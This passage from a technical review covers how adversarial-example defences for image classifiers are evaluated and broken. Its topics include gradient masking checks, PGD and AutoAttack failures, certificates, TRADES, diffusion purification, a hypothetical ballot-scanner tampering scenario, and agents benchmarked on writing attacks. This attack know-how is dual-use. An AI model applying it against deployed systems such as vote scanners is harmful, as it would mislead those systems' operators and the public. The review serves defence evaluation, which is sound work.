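| Wrong point returned | The attack passed through an adversarial example but ended elsewhere | Save the best point found |
| Attack stopped too early | The last ten steps still supplied at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | More steps or a different step size |
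| Attack on the wrong model | The example fools a substitute but not the defended model | Include every part of the defence in the attack |
| Attack stuck in a bad region | The attack fails even with no limit on the perturbation | Change the loss |

Running the tests in the following order saves computation. An evaluator first checks about ten images for missing gradients and a noisy loss, because a full attack is pointless until these are fixed. After the full attack, the evaluator checks whether it returned the wrong points, stopped early or failed to transfer. The evaluator runs the unlimited attack last, if the full attack still fails and nothing else explains why.

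On a bumpy loss, PGD can find an adversarial example at step 30 and move off it by step 40. Code that returns only the last point then reports that the attack failed. Pintor and colleagues found this programming error in the PGD code of the four most widely used Python attack libraries.

The checks were tested on defences whose original evaluations were known to be wrong, using 100 images for each. For defensive distillation, the check for missing gradients fired, and computing the loss from the raw scores reduced accuracy under attack from 95% to 1%. An ensemble of networks had appeared robust only because its designers stopped PGD after ten steps, and with 100 steps its accuracy fell from 48% to 0%. The accuracy of a JPEG compression defence fell from 74% to 1% once the attack included the compression step. None of the checks fired for an undefended network or for an adversarially trained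 one, whose accuracy under attack stayed at 48%.

K-winners-take-all triggered four of the six checks. Pintor and colleagues changed the attack to average the loss over 2,000 random perturbations, keep the best point and run for more steps, which lowered accuracy from 67% to 9%. This is about half the accuracy that remained under AutoAttack on the full test set. The new attack still triggered two checks, so 9% may also be too high.

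A loss that ignores the scale of the outputs can also fail. One defence in these tests gives nearly equal scores to all classes when an image looks unfamiliar. The DLR's denominator then becomes extremely small and the loss saturates. PGD with the DLR left this defence at 20% accuracy, while PGD with cross-entropy left it at 2%.

The unlimited-attack check seems prone to false alarms. It flagged six published robust models, and Pintor and colleagues concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable. For the network by Carmon and colleagues, the unlimited attack failed on three or four of ten images, depending on the loss. However, Gomes's unlimited PGD reduced the same network's accuracy to 0%. The four attacks in AutoAttack had left its accuracy between 59.5% and 66.6%; the gradient-based attacks gave similar results, and the gradient-free Square Attack was the weakest. The failures were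 therefore more likely due to how the unlimited attack was run than to the network's gradients.

Pintor and colleagues point out that a stronger attack may still succeed even if none of the checks detects a problem. They compare their method to software testing, which can find known kinds of bugs but cannot show that a program has no bugs. The check for early stopping also does not work on attacks of fewer than ten steps, such as the three-step PGD attack that left Pan's collapsed network at 86% accuracy.

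### The CLEVER score

An attack that finds an adversarial example proves that one exists at that distance, but it cannot rule out a closer one. CLEVER, a score that Weng and colleagues proposed in 2018, estimates a distance below which no attack can succeed. If the correct class leads by 2 points and that lead shrinks by at most 10 points per unit of distance, an attacker must move the image by at least $2/10 = 0.2$. CLEVER estimates this maximum rate from the gradients at randomly chosen points near the image, so it needs no attack.

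The CLEVER score relies on gradients, and Goodfellow designed the staircase model as a counterexample to it. Every sampled point almost certainly falls on a flat step, so the estimated slope is zero and the estimated safe distance is unlimited. Yet in the one-pixel version, moving the pixel from 0.42 to just past 0.5 changes the label.

One could object that CLEVER is only meant for functions without jumps. Goodfellow answered this by replacing each jump with a very steep ramp. If the ramps take up a billionth of each pixel's range, then even with 3,072 pixel values and 1,000 sampled points, the chance that any sampled value falls on a ramp is

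$$3{,}072 \times 1{,}000 \times 10^{-9} \approx 0.3\% .$$

The function now has no jumps, but the samples almost never reveal how steep it is.

Rounding in ordinary computer arithmetic can have the same effect as a deliberate staircase. A unit in the network can saturate until its computed gradient is exactly zero, and CLEVER then gives a high score. An evaluator who knows about the problem can remove the rounding step or fix the saturation, and may then get a reasonable estimate, but a high score alone doesn't show whether either fix is needed.

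Goodfellow objects that an estimate of a bound is not a bound. A proof avoids this weakness because it covers every perturbation within the budget and does not depend on sampled gradients. Proofs are hard to obtain for large networks, but on easier tasks they can show how accurate an attack's estimate is. One MNIST network in Croce and Hein's tests was trained so that its robustness would be provable. A proof guarantees that its robust accuracy is at least 93.32% at a budget of 0.3. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, so the true figure lies within that 0.64-point range.

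## Is passing the standard tests enough?

Attack-based tests cannot prove that a model's gradients are sound, so evaluators disagree about what evidence is enough. Some want every defence to face the same strong set of attacks, others want an attack designed for each defence, and a third group accepts only a mathematical proof.

### Fixed suites, tailored attacks and certificates

A fixed suite such as Croce and Hein's AutoAttack makes results comparable because it runs the same attacks on every defence. It also removes the temptation to stop improving an attack once the defence looks robust.

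Designers know a fixed test suite in advance, which weakens it. If they try many ideas and keep those that score well, they will keep robust models but also any that happen to defeat only these particular attacks. In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues argued in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that evaluators must design an attack around each defence's own mechanism, and they broke thirteen published defences this way. But tailoring attacks takes expert time, and a high robust accuracy may only mean that the expert stopped before finding an attack that works.

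There is some evidence that AutoAttack leaves room for better attacks. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that the Margin Decomposition attack beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. The survey credits at least one other attack to the wrong authors, so this figure needs checking.

A certificate avoids the search for attacks. In randomised smoothing, the best-known method for large networks, the model classifies many copies of an image, each with fresh random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ on every pixel value, and returns the most common label. If a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies gets that label, no perturbation with an overall length below

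$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the result. Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point below which a share $p$ of a standard normal distribution lies. The guarantee depends only on the labels, so masked gradients cannot inflate it.

The formula also shows how much noise a guarantee requires. If all of 10,000 noisy copies get the same label, $p$ is at least 0.9993 with 99.9% confidence, and $R$ is about $3.2\sigma$. On CIFAR-10, a perturbation of 8/255 per pixel value can have a length of up to 1.74, so covering it requires $\sigma$ of at least 0.54, more than half the range from black to white. A network can't classify many photographs correctly with that much noise added. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) object that such guarantees cover only small perturbations and need thousands of samples per image.

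Other certificates come from verifiers, programs that mathematically check every perturbation within the budget. These programs can contain errors too. According to Talluri, a test set called SoundnessBench exposed bugs in three established verifiers.

### Label smoothing

Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022) found in *Guidance Through Surrogate* that PGD can fail to reveal that one-step training has failed if the model is trained with label smoothing, which teaches it to be less than fully confident. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM, after adding random noise of up to six times the budget. Without smoothing, PGD reduced the model's accuracy to 0%. As they lowered the target probability for the correct class from 1 to 0.25, accuracy under 20-step PGD rose to about 75%.

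The smoothing did this only in combination with one-step training. When they trained with ten attack steps instead, most of the masking disappeared.

Feature Scattering, a published defence, also combines a one-step attack with strong smoothing. The table gives its accuracy at 8/255 under 100-step PGD, the four attacks in AutoAttack, and a new attack by Naseer and colleagues.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
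|---|---|---|
| PGD, 100 steps | 68.6 | 42.0 |
| AutoAttack's PGD, cross-entropy | 64.2 | 44.8 |
| AutoAttack's PGD, DLR | 48.9 | 3.0 |
| FAB | 40.8 | 8.3 |
| Square | 59.1 | 24.7 |
| New attack, 50 steps | 40.9 | 1.1 |

The new attack uses a surrogate, a second model with reliable gradients. It pushes the defended model's scores towards the surrogate's scores for the perturbed image and away from the defended model's scores for the original image. It also uses the surrogate's scores to rescale the defended model's scores.

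Naseer and colleagues explain the masking by arguing that label smoothing always weakens the training gradient, but their proof fails for the correct class. If the model gives that class a probability of 0.9, the gradient with respect to its score is $0.9 - 1 = -0.1$ with ordinary labels and $0.9 - 0.5 = 0.4$ with a smoothed target of 0.5, which is four times as large in magnitude.

The poor results of the cross-entropy attacks suggest a different mechanism. On CIFAR-100 with a target of 0.5, a well-fitted model gives each of the 99 wrong classes a probability of about 0.005. The input gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then

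$$-0.5\,\nabla_x z_y + 0.005\sum_{j \ne y} \nabla_x z_j,$$

where $z_j$ is the score of class $j$ and $y$ is the correct class. The attack lowers the correct score and raises all the others slightly, but to change the label it only has to raise one of them above the correct score. The DLR loss concentrates on the strongest rival, which would explain why it does so much better here.

Naseer and colleagues write that defences of this kind generally pass the five checks from 2018. Yet Square Attack, which is black-box, beat white-box cross-entropy PGD on both datasets in the table, and a black-box attack beating a white-box one is among the five warning signs. An evaluator whose only black-box test was a weak transfer attack could have missed this sign. AutoAttack would have revealed the whole problem on CIFAR-10 and nearly all of it on CIFAR-100. The new attack's main advantage is speed, as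 it took 88 minutes on CIFAR-100, compared with 43 hours for AutoAttack.

### TRADES

TRADES is a widely used form of adversarial training that balances accuracy on clean images against stability under attack. Writing $f(x)$ for the model's output probabilities, it minimises

$$\text{CE}(f(x), y) + \beta \max_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} \text{KL}\big(f(x),\, f(x+\delta)\big),$$

where CE is the cross-entropy loss and KL measures how far the two sets of probabilities differ. The attack in training takes many steps and never uses the correct label.

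Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, found that the same settings can produce a sound model or a masked one, depending on the random seed. These are two of their CIFAR-100 runs with $\beta = 3$, a batch size of 256 and a learning rate of 0.1:

| Run | No attack | PGD, 10 steps | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.6 | 24.4 | 24.3 | 20.3 |
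| Masked | 55.9 | 28.7 | 12.2 | 10.4 |

A researcher who compared the two runs by their accuracy on clean inputs and under PGD would have published the one with gradient masking. The same bias can affect which checkpoint is chosen within a run, because many researchers pick the one with the best accuracy under PGD.

Li and colleagues repeated training ten times for each setting and counted a run as masked if Square Attack beat PGD by at least 8 points. With $\beta = 3$, all ten runs were masked at a batch size of 128, seven at 256 and none at 512. With $\beta = 1$, every run was masked at all three batch sizes. With $\beta = 6$, one run was masked at 128 and none at the larger sizes. Lowering the learning rate to 0.01 prevented masking at $\beta = 3$, even with a batch size of 128.

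In the masked run the researchers studied most closely, accuracy on attacked training images briefly rose above accuracy on the clean images. This resembles label leaking, but the attack doesn't use the label. The researchers think the model settled into a state where its output is hard to change with gradient-based attacks, without learning any particular pattern. When the masking began, the KL term's contribution to the training gradient spiked, while the clean images' contribution stayed fairly steady.

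To detect masking during training, they measure how much an attack could still gain if the loss were linear from its final point. For a perturbation $\delta$ and the input gradient $g$ at $x + \delta$, this is

$$\varepsilon\sum_i |g_i| - \sum_i \delta_i g_i .$$

A pixel contributes nothing to the total if it is already at the limit in the direction of its gradient, and $2\varepsilon|g_i|$ if it is at the opposite limit. A high total means that the attack has not converged. When the total passes a threshold, Li and colleagues add random noise to the training images, which they recommend as a way to recover the model. Some masked runs also recovered without intervention.

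Comparing Square Attack with PGD catches this failure, as does AutoAttack. But an evaluator has to test every trained model, because a good result for one seed doesn't guarantee a good result for another. The same problem affects tailored attacks, because an expert who breaks or fails to break one released model has tested only one of the models the method can produce.

### Ballot readers with vanishing gradients

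Masking can also arise in undefended networks if the task is easy enough. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained networks without any defence to decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. PGD often failed against these networks because the gradients were exactly zero.

For one marked bubble, a ResNet-20 gave scores of 49.2 for "marked" and −48.6 for "blank". The probability of "blank" was therefore about $e^{-97.8} \approx 3 \times 10^{-43}$. The computer rounded this to zero, and the gradient vanished, as it had in defensive distillation. For a similar image, the scores were only 36.6 apart, and the gradient did not vanish.

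(In 32-bit arithmetic, $3 \times 10^{-43}$ is slightly above the smallest number that can be stored, but below the range with full precision. Some hardware and software replace such numbers with zero, which probably happened here.)

AutoAttack's usual remedy for saturated outputs does not work on this task. The DLR loss divides by the difference between the highest and third-highest scores, and a network with two classes has no third score. Mahmood and colleagues dropped the denominator and used

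$$-(z_y - z_{\text{other}}),$$

whose slope with respect to each score is always 1 or −1, however confident the network is. The next table gives the accuracy of two ResNet-20 networks under AutoAttack's version of PGD. One trained only on clear marks and blanks, and the other also saw doubtful marks.

| Budget | Clear marks, cross-entropy | Clear marks, new loss | Doubtful marks too, cross-entropy | Doubtful marks too, new loss |
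|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 100 | 100 | 16.8 | 0 |
| 8/255 | 100 | 100 | 30.4 | 0 |
| 16/255 | 100 | 99.5 | 64.7 | 0 |
| 64/255 | 100 | 50.0 | 64.5 | 0 |
| 255/255 | 100 | 0 | 64.4 | 0 |

Two of the five warning signs appear in the cross-entropy results: the unlimited attack fails on many images, and one network's accuracy rises with the budget. Checking for zero gradients would also reveal the masking. The convergence measure used for TRADES would miss it, because the measure is zero whenever the gradient is zero, and a value of zero is taken to mean that the attack has fully converged. The network trained on clear marks shows that a masked model can also be robust at small budgets, where its accuracy stayed at 100% under attacks using either loss.

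Mahmood and colleagues believed they were the first to see this in undefended models, although Gupta and Ajanthan's binary networks had saturated in much the same way.

How much robust accuracy is enough also depends on the use. Suppose 45% of voters choose one candidate, 43% choose the other and 12% leave the race blank. A dishonest printer adds an invisible perturbation to the second candidate's bubble on every ballot, and the scanner misreads a blank bubble as marked 10% of the time. The second candidate gains 1.2 points from blank ballots. On another 4.5% of ballots, the scanner sees votes for both candidates, and if 30% of those voters submit the ballot anyway, the first candidate loses 1.35 points. The second candidate then wins by 44.2% to 43.65%, even though the scanner's network has 90% robust accuracy on blank bubbles.

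Printing and scanning removed much of the perturbation. With perturbations of 16/255, a small convolutional network misclassified every blank bubble in digital form but none after printing and scanning. A linear classifier misclassified all of them in both forms. Mahmood and colleagues tested common types of model, not any manufacturer's scanner.

### Diffusion-based purification

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise step by step. As a defence, it adds enough random noise to an image to drown the perturbation, removes the noise again, and passes the cleaned image to an ordinary classifier. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced the best-known version, DiffPure. Its robust accuracy has fallen repeatedly since, along with that of similar defences:

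| Evaluation | Accuracy left (%) |
|---|---|
| DiffPure on CIFAR-10, original evaluation | 70.64 |
| Attack designed for diffusion defences | 46.88 |
| PGD with gradients averaged over the noise | 46.84 |
| Attack with the randomness controlled | 16.8 |
| Corrected gradients and repeated purification | below 17.19 |

The second figure comes from *DiffAttack* (2023) and the third from *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023). *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites the fourth, and the last is from Kassis and colleagues. The drop from 46.8% to about 17% partly reflects a change in what counts as a successful attack, so the later figures are not simply better measurements of the same quantity.

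Much of the difficulty was in computing the gradient. Cleaning one image takes many passes through a large network, and storing every intermediate result for the backward pass needs too much memory. BPDA avoids the backward pass through the purifier by substituting the identity function, but it works poorly here. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that a diffusion model, unlike JPEG compression or simple blurring, changes even clean images considerably, so the identity function approximates it poorly.

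An exact method is to save only the image at each step and recompute the rest during the backward pass. Kassis and colleagues found faults in every earlier implementation of this that they examined:

- Rounding in a software library could make the backward pass evaluate the diffusion model at slightly different times from the forward pass.
- Some defences steer the cleaning by comparing its output with the original image, and the code left out the gradient through that comparison. In recent versions that start from pure noise, this comparison is the only way the input affects the output.
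- Most attacks averaged over too few random samples, because the code processed them one at a time. Kassis and colleagues used up to 128.

They also objected to testing each adversarial image with only one random purification. Suppose the classifier mislabels an image after one purification in five. A single test gives the right label 80% of the time. If the attacker can submit the image ten times and needs only one success, the probability that the defence holds is $0.8^{10}$, or 11%. If the defender purifies 100 copies and takes a majority vote, the label is almost always right. The appropriate test therefore depends on how many attempts an attacker gets, which might be ten for a login system that then blocks the user, or unlimited for a spam filter.

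Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, had already pointed out the risk from repeated submissions. They also proposed an attack that concentrates on the more vulnerable purifications, because averaging over all of them can give a useless direction. Kassis and colleagues found that such specialised attacks did worse than standard ones once the gradients were computed correctly. With Kassis and colleagues' code, AutoAttack became much stronger, though the 2023 evaluation had found it weaker than PGD with averaging.

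This case complicates the argument for tailored attacks. The evaluators needed to understand the defence, but mainly to compute its gradient correctly. Once they had done that, a standard attack worked better than the tailored ones.

Majority voting restored part of the robustness against standard attacks. Kassis and colleagues then brought accuracy close to 0% with smooth changes that spread over many neighbouring pixels. They contrast these changes with attacks under the usual limits on perturbation size, so the result is weaker evidence about robustness within those limits.

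The usual black-box check would not have caught the problem. In the original evaluation, DiffPure was more accurate under Square Attack than under AutoAttack, as a sound model should be, but the random noise also hinders Square Attack. AutoAttack's version for randomised models was also unreliable, as *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) notes that it was sometimes weaker than the standard version. A finite-difference check with the random noise held fixed could have exposed the wrong gradients, and classifying each adversarial image several times would have shown how much the result depended on chance.

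### Inferences from a few checks in 2026

Researchers still use the warning signs as a list of conditions to satisfy. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe A3, a module that rescales the activations in a late layer of an adversarially trained network. They report that accuracy falls with more attack steps and with larger budgets, and that Square Attack is weaker than the gradient-based attacks. From this they infer that A3 does not rely on obfuscated gradients.

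Their other results suggest that it partly does. These are the accuracies of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Network | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training only | 47.5 | 44.3 |
| Trained with A3, module off in testing | 48.9 | 46.7 |
| Trained with A3, module on | 57.0 | 47.3 |

Switching the module on adds 8.1 points of accuracy under PGD but only 0.6 under AutoAttack. Most of the apparent gain comes from making cross-entropy PGD less effective, while the real gain seems to come mostly from how A3 changes training. An attack that uses the difference between scores left 52.3% accuracy, compared with 57.0% under PGD, although it was slightly weaker than PGD on the network without A3. The module also lowered the network's average confidence in its wrong answers under PGD from 63.8% to 43.8%, which resembles the effect of label smoothing.

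The three checks missed this because they only test which of two attacks is stronger. If masking makes PGD ten points weaker, PGD can still improve with more steps and beat Square Attack. A more sensitive check is to compare the gap between PGD and AutoAttack with the same gap in the unmodified network. Here the gap grew from 3.2 points to 9.7. Gonçalves and colleagues ran AutoAttack, so their 3-point gain is reasonable evidence of some extra robustness. However, the formula for A3's mask includes random noise, and if that noise stays on in testing, an attack that averages over it could reduce the gain.

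Kang and Baek (2026), in *Fluently Lying*, defend a more unusual result with three checks of their own. They attacked an object detector, a network that draws labelled boxes around the things in a picture. The detector is a spiking network, whose units send all-or-nothing pulses and so have no useful derivative without a smooth stand-in. Ten-step PGD cut its precision score from 0.528 to 0.042 but left 71% of the boxes in place, nearly all of them wrong. A stronger attack with 100 steps removed 89% of the boxes, but the score was slightly higher than under ten-step PGD, at 0.056.

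A stronger attack doing less damage than a weaker one can be a sign of masking. Kang and Baek still conclude that the spiking detector's gradients are informative, because examples from other detectors do not transfer to it, an attack on the internal state of its spiking units affects only this detector, and attacks with more steps remove more boxes.

The gradients carry some information, since an attack that follows them destroys the detector's precision. But failed transfer is weak evidence against masking when the source networks work so differently, and the specialised attack improved on PGD by only 2.4 points. None of the checks shows that ten steps were enough. The attack was meant to lower the total confidence of the boxes, and it was still far from that goal after ten steps. With 100 steps of ordinary PGD, the unusual pattern had almost disappeared, so the surviving boxes may have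 remained only because the attack stopped early. Kang and Baek leave the full AutoAttack suite and attacks that query the model to future work.

### Agents that write attacks

The main objection to tailored attacks is that they need expert labour, but AI agents could remove that need. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether they can. An agent receives a defence's paper and code and has to produce images that fool the defence. The benchmark contains 51 implementations of published defences and 24 simplified ones from a course on evaluating robustness.

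An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, broke 75% of the simplified defences but only 13% of the real ones. The agent that did best on the real defences broke 21% of them and 54% of the simplified ones. Giving the agents a paper on how to attack the defence did not help much, which suggests that they struggled more with the code than with finding an idea for an attack.

People also struggle with the code. Carlini and colleagues selected 211 papers with public code and got the defences from only 46 of them to run. The rest failed mostly because of outdated libraries and missing instructions. Agents have become much better at this kind of work since early 2025, so current agents would probably far exceed these success rates.

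Talluri's AUTO-ART automates a different part of the job. It screens models for masking, then chooses among more than 50 existing attacks. Talluri reports that the screening was right in 92% of the cases it flagged, but this figure doesn't measure how many masked models it missed. Even a large library of known attacks has the main weakness of a fixed suite.

Agents that write new attacks could combine the advantages of both approaches. If evaluators gave the same agent the same computing time on every defence, the attacks would differ but the effort would be comparable. Anyone could easily confirm a success by checking that the images stay within the perturbation budget and running them through the defended model. A failure would still give only an upper limit on robust accuracy, and evaluators would have to repeat the test as agents improved.
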